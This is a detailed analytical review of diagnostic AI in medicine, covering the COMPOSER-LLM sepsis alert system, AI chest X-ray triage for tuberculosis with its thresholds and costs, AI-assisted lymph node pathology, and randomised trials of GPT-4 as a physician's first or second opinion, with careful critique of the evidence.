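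Unlike a rule such as qSOFA, a model such as Epic's can combine dozens of measurements and warn clinicians before a patient's vital signs are plainly abnormal. Wong and colleagues write that the second version of Epic's model is more accurate than qSOFA and similar scores, and that reported results are better still for some systems, including TREWS and COMPOSER, a model developed in San Diego. A hospital can also adjust a model's threshold to suit its staffing, whereas qSOFA has only four possible scores.

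It is much less clear whether this accuracy saves more lives. In SCREEN, doctors agreed with about a third of the alerts from qSOFA, a simple rule known to miss many early cases. That is not far below the 38% for TREWS. The most direct comparison is a trial at two intensive care units, cited by Arabi and colleagues, which tested an ordinary electronic alert with and without an added machine-learning model. The group with the model had shorter stays (10.3 days against 13.0) and lower mortality. However, in two other intensive care trials, each with just over 400 patients, electronic sepsis alerts made no difference to outcomes.

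*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in emergency care in Thailand. Of the patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. This result shows that such an alert can speed up treatment, but not that patients do better. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether the second Epic model affected patients' outcomes.

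Someone also has to retrain a complex model, choose a local threshold and check that the threshold still works, which a three-item rule does not require. This work may be worthwhile if the model's alerts lead to an inexpensive response. Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic model was useful only where the threshold probability for acting was low, which by the earlier formula means that the harm of a false alarm is small compared with the benefit of catching a case. Its PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. An alert like this can justify sending a nurse to the bedside or repeating a blood test, but it is too weak to justify antibiotics on its own.

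## Sepsis alerts: a second automated check for uncertain scores only

A hospital can reduce false sepsis alerts by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more patients with sepsis. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego) instead built COMPOSER-LLM, which sends an alert immediately when a score is high. When a score is near the threshold, a large language model (LLM) first searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of other illnesses that look like it. The system builds on an older model, COMPOSER, which could already decline to score a patient.

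### A model that can decline to give a score

Every hour, COMPOSER checks whether a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements resemble the data it was trained on before using them to calculate a sepsis score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for this check, called conformal prediction. The model stores one set of examples from patients with sepsis and another from patients without it, and measures how unusual the new data would be in each set. The new data do not fit a set if no more than 5% of its examples are as unusual. If the data fit neither set, COMPOSER labels them "indeterminate" instead of calculating a score.

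Abstaining is meant to avoid giving staff a score that has no sound basis. For example, COMPOSER fills gaps in a new patient's record with average values, so a seriously ill patient with few test results could get a low score, which staff might take as reassurance. Data-entry errors and unfamiliar kinds of patients can produce false alarms.

COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the hourly records of patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and about 8% of those from patients with it. In emergency departments at Emory University, it raised 78% fewer false alarms than a standard neural network. We cannot attribute the whole reduction to the indeterminate label, because the two models also differed in other ways. The reported PPV rose only from 13.0% to 13.4%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms.

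Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest that the label could prompt a doctor to order missing tests, and that a hospital could treat a rising share of indeterminate cases as a sign that its model needs retraining. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned clinicians to AI advice that either did or did not withhold doubtful predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but it increased the number of conditions that clinicians missed.

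UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. A nurse who opens a flagged patient's record sees the alert and the main reasons for it, and can answer "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in more than half of cases.

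Over the first five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. Mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers expected about four false alarms for each true one (a PPV of about 20%).

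### From the notes to an alert

COMPOSER used a single threshold of 0.6, while COMPOSER-LLM has two. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and a score below 0.5 triggers no alert. Between these values, the PPV was low and nearly constant, so a patient with a score of 0.7 was hardly more likely to have sepsis than one with a score of 0.55. The measurements used to calculate the score could not distinguish patients in this range who had sepsis from those who did not, but a doctor's notes might contain information that could, such as a description of heart failure or a radiologist's reading of an X-ray.

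*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second check that looks for about 50 signs, such as fever or jaundice, in the patient's notes. For each sign, the software retrieves the five most relevant passages, and an LLM called Mixtral then answers whether the sign is present and briefly justifies its answer. Mixtral answers each question three times, and the system uses the majority answer.

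A separate calculator uses these answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, influenza and a blood clot in the lung. For each condition, it multiplies a starting probability by the probability of each detected sign in someone with that condition. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the LLM has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

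*A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Shashikumar and Nemati) lists the values from a simpler version of the calculator. In sepsis, fever has a probability of 0.9 and fast breathing 0.7, and their product is 0.63. If the corresponding values for heart failure were 0.05 and 0.8, their product would be 0.04, and sepsis would rank higher unless heart failure was at least 16 times as common to begin with.

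These products are not probabilities of disease. Multiplying the values assumes that signs occur independently in people with the same condition, but some, such as fever and raised inflammatory markers, tend to occur together. The researchers also tuned the values to improve the alerts. One value sets the probability of organ dysfunction in sepsis at 0, although sepsis by definition involves organ dysfunction. The calculator's output is therefore best treated as a ranking, which is enough for the alert rule.

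Checking only the uncertain scores keeps computing costs low. The LLM service ran about ten times a day on a server that cost $5.67 an hour and could be turned off between runs. In the simpler version, a smaller model on a $1.21-an-hour server did about as well. Development cost far more. In a blog post, *COMPOSER-LLM*, the researchers said federal grants for the original COMPOSER totaled more than $10 million over five years.

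### Results from 754 emergency visits

The researchers ran the system in both emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024 without showing nurses its alerts. They analysed 754 visits, 139 of them by patients who developed sepsis. The table also includes a simpler version, in which the calculator estimated the likelihood of sepsis without comparing it with other conditions. The third row is calculated from the PPVs.

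| | COMPOSER alone | With LLM: likelihood of sepsis only | With LLM: ranked list of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit full of patients like these, false alarms would fall from about 16 a day to four. The system had performed similarly on records from late 2023, raising the PPV from 22.6% to 52.9%, so the improvement over these six weeks is unlikely to be due to chance.

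Testing flagged patients a second time normally lowers sensitivity, because the second test wrongly rejects some patients who have sepsis. Here, sensitivity stayed the same because the researchers also lowered the score needed for consideration from 0.6 to 0.5, which added enough patients with sepsis to make up for those wrongly rejected.

The 70.8% applies to only some emergency patients with sepsis. The study excluded patients whose score never exceeded 0.5 and those who already had sepsis when the predictions began, two hours after they were first assessed.

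The researchers' method of counting false alarms casts more doubt on the result. They counted an alert as correct if a patient with sepsis had severe sepsis anywhere in the top five diagnoses, but as false only if a patient without sepsis had it ranked first. The alert rule, however, requires only that severe sepsis be in the top five. If a patient had heart failure and not sepsis, but severe sepsis ranked third and infection was suspected, the nurse would receive a false alert that the PPV of 58.2% doesn't include. The figure of 0.7 false alarms per true one is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be much higher.

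The simpler version produces no ranked list, so this counting rule should not affect its PPV of 36.3%, which makes that figure the safer guide to what the notes add. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, describes COMPOSER-LLM as an early pilot and reports a PPV of about 32% to 36%, which matches the simpler version's.

### What the language model is good for

The researchers also tried asking the LLM directly whether a patient with an uncertain score had sepsis. In the 2023 records, this version had a PPV of 35.1% and a sensitivity of 34.4%, less than half the full system's sensitivity. Both versions sent the same automatic alerts for scores above 0.75, so the difference comes from the uncertain scores, where the full system used the LLM to find signs and left the diagnosis to the calculator. The LLM they used is now old, and a current one might be better at making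 the diagnosis itself.

Comparing sepsis with other conditions also appeared to work better than estimating the likelihood of sepsis alone, which makes clinical sense. A fast pulse and low blood pressure fit sepsis but may fit internal bleeding better, and a calculator that considers only sepsis cannot account for that. However, the lenient counting of false alarms favours the ranked list, so its advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

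LLMs make errors even when finding signs in notes. In one example from Shashikumar and Nemati, Mixtral answered that a patient had neither low blood pressure nor a fast pulse, then cited both as evidence of organ dysfunction. Healthcare Purchasing News' *LLM Accurately Extracted Presenting Signs and Symptoms of Sepsis* reports on a separate study, in which an LLM extracted signs of sepsis with a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 68.4% compared with a physician's review. The LLM missed about three in ten of the signs the physician found, and about three in ten of the signs it reported were wrong.

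### A second check that depends on the same doctors

Two physicians reviewed the charts of 50 patients whose alerts had counted as false. They agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. The researchers argue that these patients would also have benefited from an alert, and in their blog post they put the "effective" PPV above 80%. In the paper's abstract, they write that the 62% "had bacterial infections", but the physicians had judged only whether one was suspected.

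The review only weakly supports the system. For uncertain scores, the alert rule already required a suspicion of infection in the notes, so unsurprisingly, physicians reading the charts often found one. If the treating doctor had written down that suspicion, the alert may have added little. Both reviewers were authors of the study, and Shashikumar and colleagues disclosed in the preprint that two other authors had co-founded a company to commercialise decision-support tools.

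The same problem affects the main accuracy figures. As with the first Epic Sepsis Model, an alert may only reflect what the doctor already suspects. If a doctor writes in the notes that a patient may have pneumonia, the LLM is more likely to confirm the alert. The same suspicion leads the doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define a sepsis case.

COMPOSER-LLM made predictions only for patients who had not yet received antibiotics. This limits the problem but does not remove it, because a doctor can write down a suspicion before the first dose. There is some evidence that the LLM does more than detect suspicion. Among patients for whom doctors had already ordered cultures and antibiotics, the second check raised the PPV from 58.4% to 81.3%. However, the counting rule may inflate this figure too, and a warning is least useful for these patients.

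The second check can also delay an alert, because it cannot start until there is a note to search. Under the old threshold, a score of 0.7 would have triggered an alert immediately. A short delay would not show up in the accuracy figures, because any alert in the 48 hours before sepsis began counted as correct.

### What happened when clinicians saw the alerts

UC San Diego switched its live alerts to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the previous 20. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts before the switch and 18% to 22% after it. This statistically significant drop suggests that clinicians found the new alerts more plausible. But the second check blocks uncertain alerts when the notes contain no suspicion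 of infection, so this answer should become less common even if the alerts don't predict sepsis any better.

The rise in alerts is harder to explain. Alerts went from about 127 a month in the 20 months before the change (2,539 in total) to about 247 a month in the eight months after it (1,978 in total). In the silent test, the second check had cut alerts by more than half. At these rates, clinicians answered "no infection suspected" about 35 times a month before the change and about 50 times a month after it, so their workload from unwanted alerts may have grown. The lower threshold and the false alarms that the silent test did not count could both have contributed to the rise. The two periods may also differ in how many patients came or how the hospital counted alerts. The earlier figure of 235 alerts a month for COMPOSER's first five months is hard to reconcile with an average of 127 a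 month over 20 months.

The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. A non-significant result is not enough to support the abstract's conclusion that the LLM did not delay treatment. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 280 minutes after the change, compared with at least 249 before it.

A separate trial at UC San Diego could also have affected treatment times. From December 2024, it randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to either rapid LLM-generated feedback on their sepsis care or the usual, much slower feedback, according to the trial record reproduced by Syfrah (2026). The trial overlapped with the last four months of the follow-up, so some doctors may have given antibiotics sooner because of the feedback rather than the new alerts. The follow-up did not report deaths. Shashikumar and Nemati had already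 called for randomised trials to find out whether COMPOSER-LLM helps patients.

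## Tuberculosis and pathology: using AI to decide who gets a confirmatory test

COMPOSER-LLM's second check searched doctors' notes, so it could repeat the doctors' own suspicions. A laboratory test's result does not depend on what anyone already believes about the patient. But laboratory tests cost money, and laboratories can run only a limited number each day, so some clinics use AI to help choose which patients to test.

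The main example is tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. It killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, and roughly one in four people with active TB remains undiagnosed or unreported, as Harkare, Verjans and colleagues note in *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (2026). Screening teams take a digital X-ray machine to a neighbourhood, and AI software gives each chest X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100. People whose X-rays score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. In the programme Harkare and colleagues studied, an AI reading cost $0.80 and an Xpert test $10.51.

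### What the World Health Organization recommends

In an influential early comparison, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Qin and colleagues ran five AI products on the X-rays of almost 24,000 people who had come to TB screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone also had an Xpert test. Each product could have halved the number of Xpert tests while still flagging more than 90% of the people with TB. Newer versions have since replaced some of those products, and TB is much more common among people who come to such centres than in the general population.

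The World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended this kind of software in 2021. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how its experts compared three products with human readers, with each product's threshold set to give 90% sensitivity. The ranges of accuracy overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between software and people. One drawback they noted is that the software checks only for TB, while a human reader might notice another lung disease.

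WHO (2025) has kept its recommendation that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in people aged 15 and over, wherever TB screening is recommended. The recommendation is conditional, and Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, describe the certainty of the evidence behind it as low to moderate. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation. In its announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO stressed that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

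WHO does not set a threshold. In the evaluations it reviewed, accuracy differed substantially between places even with the same product and threshold, so WHO considers local calibration essential. (In this field, "calibration" means choosing a threshold, not matching probabilities to outcomes.) Old TB scars can raise the score, and TB can look unusual on the X-rays of people with HIV. Software updates can also change the best threshold. In a South African programme, three successive versions of one product, CAD4TB, were about equally accurate, but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20.

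Other studies have tested the software on people who already had symptoms. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a 2025 review, cites a 2020 study in Karachi in which two products each had 93% sensitivity, with specificities of 75% and 69%. In a 2024 study of 1,392 adults in Lesotho and South Africa, nearly half of them with HIV, CAD4TB had a specificity of 68% at 90% sensitivity.

### Choosing a threshold in Manila

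The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists several ways to choose a threshold, from a full research study to "set and forget". *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières team used an approach between these two in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila.

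Before the team used AI, its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people, though not necessarily the same ones. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. It also calculated that it could refer at most 35% of people, because it screened up to 87 a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people with high scores. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28.

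Nearly eight months later, the team looked at how many tests were positive at each score level and considered raising the threshold. The table shows what different thresholds would have meant for people already tested. The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60.

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert tests | 2,218 | 1,816 | 639 |
| TB cases found | 340 | 333 | 252 |
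| Cases missed, compared with 28 | – | 7 | 88 |
| Tests per case found | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saves 402 tests but misses seven more cases, one for every 57 tests saved. Raising it again from 32 to 60 saves another 1,177 tests but misses 81 more cases, one for every 15 tests saved. The team chose 32 and judged the manufacturer's threshold unacceptable because it would have missed 26% of the known cases. At the southern African price, 57 Xpert tests cost about $600, and some programmes would pay that to find one more person with TB. The laboratory's capacity also mattered in Tondo, because many residents move often and may be gone before a late result arrives.

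After the change, the share of screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a relative fall of about 14%, compared with the 2% predicted in the table. The share of people referred also fell further than expected, to 24.7%, so the team was probably screening a somewhat healthier group. A programme that tracks only the share found to have TB could easily mistake such a shift in who is screened for an effect of the threshold.

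*Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes a trial phase of a Nigerian programme in which a threshold of 40 flagged more people than the team could test. It flagged 41% of the people screened, so an average of 96 people a day needed a test, but the team's machines could run only 32. More than a third of the samples went to other laboratories or waited longer than the 48-hour target, and 15% of the people who needed a test could not produce sputum on the spot.

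### What it costs to find a case

Harkare and colleagues calculated the cost of finding a case in TB TRIAGE+, a trial that screened 20,023 adults in South Africa and Lesotho. The trial compared two strategies on the same people. In one, everyone above a CAD4TB threshold had an Xpert test. In the other, people with middling scores first had a finger-prick blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, and had Xpert only if their CRP was raised. Like COMPOSER-LLM, the second strategy adds a check only for uncertain scores, and the researchers expected it to save money.

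| | AI score only | AI score, then CRP for middling scores |
|---|---|---|
| TB cases found | 72 | 60 |
| Total cost | $392,695 | $449,175 |
| Cost per case found | $5,454 | $7,486 |

Adding the CRP blood test made screening more expensive and less sensitive. A CRP test costs $3.51, a third as much as an Xpert test, so it saves money only if more than a third of the people who take it then don't need Xpert. Many conditions besides TB raise CRP, and Harkare and colleagues suggest that the strategy might work better where those conditions are less common.

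AI readings made up about 4% of the cost of the simpler strategy. Most of the money went on staff, vehicles and equipment, so the cost per case depended heavily on how many of the people screened had TB. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have been $2,887.

Raising the threshold can do little to lower the average cost. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, a study in Uganda, estimates that raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the share of people who need a test from 16% to 6.5%. But the cost per positive Xpert result would fall only from $1,299 to $1,151, because the programme would pay for more X-rays to find each case. Screening 80 people a day instead of 47 would save more, bringing the cost down to $985.

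The average cost per case also does not show how much it costs to find the last few cases. The Ugandan figures imply that the higher threshold would miss roughly one in seven of the cases found at the lower one, and that finding those cases costs more than $2,000 each. A health ministry choosing between the two thresholds should consider that $2,000 rather than the $148 difference between the averages.

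*Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* (2026) also puts a value on the missed cases. Raising the threshold from 51 to 56 lowered sensitivity from 91.5% to 90.4%, and the saving on tests almost exactly offset the value of the health lost. A threshold of 68, where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, lowered sensitivity to 85.1%. It saved $2,985 but led to a loss of 20.5 years of healthy life, far too many to justify the saving. This supports the earlier objection to setting thresholds that way. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the estimated health loss grew much faster than the number of missed cases.

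### Lymph nodes: the AI helps, but a rule decides

Pathologists face a similar choice about extra tests. When a surgeon removes a breast tumour, the nearest lymph nodes show whether the cancer has begun to spread. A pathologist examines thin slices of these "sentinel" nodes with an ordinary stain. If no cancer is visible, Dutch guidelines call for immunohistochemistry, a stain that makes tumour cells stand out. It costs about €25 a slide, and one patient's nodes typically need about nine slides.

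van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, report the CONFIDENT-B trial at the University Medical Center Utrecht. For two weeks at a time, pathologists worked either with or without software that outlined suspicious areas in yellow, orange or red. The trial covered 190 sets of nodes, 100 of them with AI.

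Whenever the pathologist saw no cancer on the ordinary slides, with or without AI, the laboratory had to do the extra stain. AI could therefore reduce the number of extra stains only by helping the pathologist find a metastasis on those slides. This design is very safe, because a missed metastasis still goes to an independent check, but it also limits the reduction. About two-thirds of the node sets contained no cancer, and these accounted for roughly 1,100 of the 1,335 extra stains in the trial.

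Among node sets that contained cancer, the laboratory used 85 extra stains in the AI group and 150 in the control group, partly because the AI group had fewer such sets (25 against 34). Pathologists needed the extra stain to find the cancer in 40% of these sets with AI and 44% without. The control group also had more large metastases, which are easy to see. The trial's main result, a 32% lower risk of needing the stain with AI (risk ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88), depends on adjusting for metastasis size.

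| Found on the ordinary slides | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large metastases (2 mm or more) | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 |
| Micrometastases (under 2 mm) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 3 of 11 | 0 of 7 |

Pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on the ordinary slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. However, the researchers timed only 27 cases, and one pathologist read nearly all of them.

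Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI saved about €3,000, because the laboratory spent €33,275 on stains and would have spent about €36,450 without AI. This looks too high. The €36,450 is the cost of nine stains for each of 162 node sets, and the laboratory stained 154 sets. Staining the other eight would have cost €1,800, which is probably closer to the real saving. The researchers also leave out the price of the software, which they suggest might be €1 to €3 per image. The AI group had about 945 images, so the software could have cost anywhere from about half of that €1,800 to more than all of it.

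To save much more, the laboratory would have to drop the stain for some patients whose slides look clear. The researchers propose dropping it unless the patient had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, since isolated tumour cells matter only in that group. They estimate this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 patients, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 under the present rule. In support, they point out that the AI on its own marked 23 of the 24 micrometastases in the trial. But pathologists using the AI missed two of ten, including one the software had outlined in yellow and orange. Those outlines are easy to overlook because an average slide had about seven false yellow ones. The stain found both, and many patients like these would not get it under the proposed rule.

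### When AI orders more tests

AI can also increase the number of confirmatory tests. One example is its use with serum protein electrophoresis, a blood test that separates the proteins in a sample. An expert looks at the results for a spike that may indicate an M-protein, a protein made by an abnormal clone of plasma cells. Some people with an M-protein have or later develop a blood cancer. If the expert sees a possible spike, the laboratory can confirm it with a second test, immunofixation.

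*Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* (Biagioli, Lanzilao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI that reads electrophoresis traces. In one test, an AI system called AIRSPE found about 95% of M-proteins, while manual reading found 69%. But among 6,963 samples without an M-protein, AIRSPE flagged 907 and manual reading flagged 242. In routine use, each of the 665 additional false positives could prompt an immunofixation test, another blood sample or a referral. None did in the study, because every sample already had an immunofixation result.

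Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how common M-proteins are. If 5% of 1,000 patients had one, the AI would find 13 more than manual reading and raise about 91 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional M-protein. Some of the additional M-proteins would be very small, and nobody has shown that finding them earlier helps patients. Another AI system in the review had fewer false positives than the experts (99.8% specificity against 88.9%) but missed more M-proteins, so the extra false alarms are not inherent in AI.

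### An AI that chooses its own tests

In all these examples, people decided in advance which test would follow a positive result, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses the next test itself. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes it as a set of AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. The system starts with limited information about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis until it settles on an answer. The simulation keeps a running estimate of what the tests would cost.

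*Science* published the results on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Correct diagnosis | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A version designed to save money was right in 81% of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that many of the tests in the expensive versions did little to improve it. Weighing a test's price against what it might reveal is also more flexible than using a fixed threshold.

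The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for such difficult cases. The costs are estimates, not hospital bills, and simulated patients do not suffer complications from a biopsy or fail to produce a sputum sample. The complex cases were published because they were unusual, so they are little help in estimating how many needless tests the system would order for people with minor complaints. The simulation also did not include an independent check like the Xpert test or the extra stain. If MAI-DxO never lists a disease as a possibility, it may never order the test that would reveal it. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which physicians will assess the same patients independently.

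### Counting the cases that nobody tested

A programme that tests only people with high AI scores cannot count most of the cases it misses. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% to 97% for the thresholds used in Manila, but they could include only people who had a sputum test. Staff also tested people with symptoms whatever their score, but most people below the threshold were not tested, so any TB among them is missing from the calculation. This is called verification bias, and it makes the AI look more sensitive than it is.

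The error can be large. While the threshold was 28, the team screened 7,994 people, of whom 5,386 scored too low for a referral. Tests on those who scored higher found 392 cases. If 1% of the people below the threshold also had TB, the software missed 54 cases and its true sensitivity was 88%. Of the 53 people tested with scores of 24 to 27, one was positive (1.9%), about the same rate as for scores of 28 to 31 (1.5%), which hints that cases continue below the threshold.

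A programme can estimate how many cases it misses by testing a random sample of people with low scores. Suppose it had tested one in ten of the 5,386, or 539 people, and found five cases. Each would represent ten, giving an estimate of 50 missed cases and a sensitivity of 89%. With only five cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The tests would cost about $5,700 at the southern African price. A programme could get more information for the same money by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as it adjusts each result for the person's chance of being sampled. The sample has to be random because people with symptoms are more likely to have TB, so testing only them would make the estimate of missed cases too high.

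Researchers can avoid the problem by testing everyone, as Qin and colleagues did in Dhaka. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* draws partly on a study that asked all participants for two sputum samples, whatever their X-ray showed. Testing everyone is expensive in a general population, where almost all results are negative. A cheaper option is a paired comparison such as TB TRIAGE+. People who were negative under both strategies had no Xpert test, so the trial cannot measure either strategy's true sensitivity. But a case missed by both adds to neither strategy's count, so the finding that the strategy with the added blood test found 17% fewer cases is still valid.

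CONFIDENT-B has the opposite gap, because the laboratory did the extra stain only when the pathologist saw no cancer. The trial therefore counted missed metastases well but could not count false ones. If the AI's outlines had led a pathologist to report a metastasis that was not there, the laboratory would not have done the stain that could reveal the mistake, and the patient might have had unnecessary treatment. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors highly unlikely. A laboratory could check for them by staining a random sample of the nodes its pathologists report as positive.

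## Language models as a first or second opinion for physicians

A sputum test or a tissue stain can show that an AI score was wrong, but a physician who asks an LLM about a puzzling patient often has no such test to settle the matter at once. The physician gets a list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons, and has to judge the advice by reading it. Hospitals also hope the model will catch what the physician has overlooked. Whether either can check the other depends partly on which one gives a diagnosis first.

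### Access to GPT-4 was not enough

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses each physician listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

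Physicians scored only slightly higher with GPT-4 than without it, with medians of 76% and 74%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, gives the adjusted difference as 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to the model may have helped or harmed their performance slightly. Yet *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on these cases than the physicians with usual resources.

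One proposed explanation was that the physicians did not know how to question the model. About a third of them had never used generative AI. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial remains of interest mainly because it showed a gap between how well a model performs alone and how much it helps a physician.

Later studies have been more favourable on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical physician from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note that meta-analyses from 2026 also find average gains, but that results vary widely between models and types of case, and there is a substantial risk that unfavourable results went unpublished.

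### A trial of two working orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then tested whether a fixed procedure would help more than access alone. They recruited 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and reused the cases and marking scheme from the earlier trial. They gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions on how to work with a physician, but did not retrain it.

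In the "AI first" group, physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the "AI second" group, physicians worked out their answers with ordinary resources such as Google or PubMed, then pasted both the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The physician then had to decide whether to keep or revise the original answers. Physicians in the AI-first group could ask for a similar comparison, and physicians in both groups could keep discussing the case with the AI.

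The graders did not know which group an answer came from, or whether the AI had written it.

| | Mean score | Difference from usual resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did with usual resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.

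The AI-first group scored 8.9% better than the AI-second group (interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In the AI-second group, seeing the AI's advice raised the score for these decisions in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12.

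Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their collaborative design, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. The design may explain only part of the improvement. Everyone in the new trial watched a demonstration and pasted in the whole case, so skill at questioning the model mattered less. Only 8% of the participants were new to generative AI. The trial also had no group that took a second look without AI. The 75% for usual resources comes from the AI-second group's first answers, and some of those physicians might have improved them without AI.

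### Does forming an opinion first protect it?

The case for having physicians make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer rests on anchoring, the tendency for early information to pull later judgements towards it. A physician who reads "pulmonary embolism" at the top of a list may look for signs of a clot and never consider a disease missing from the list. If physicians write down their own diagnosis first, they can compare it with the AI's answer and look again when the two disagree. The GEMINI breast screening study hid the AI's result from the first readers for the same reason.

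The scores in the Everett trial showed no sign of this protection, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting it. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians alone, so anything that moved physicians towards the AI's answers would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's advice was more persuasive when it came first, which would fit the AI-first group's better final diagnoses. With a weaker AI, or on cases the AI gets wrong, that persuasiveness would lower scores. A test of protection therefore has to analyse the cases the AI gets wrong separately.

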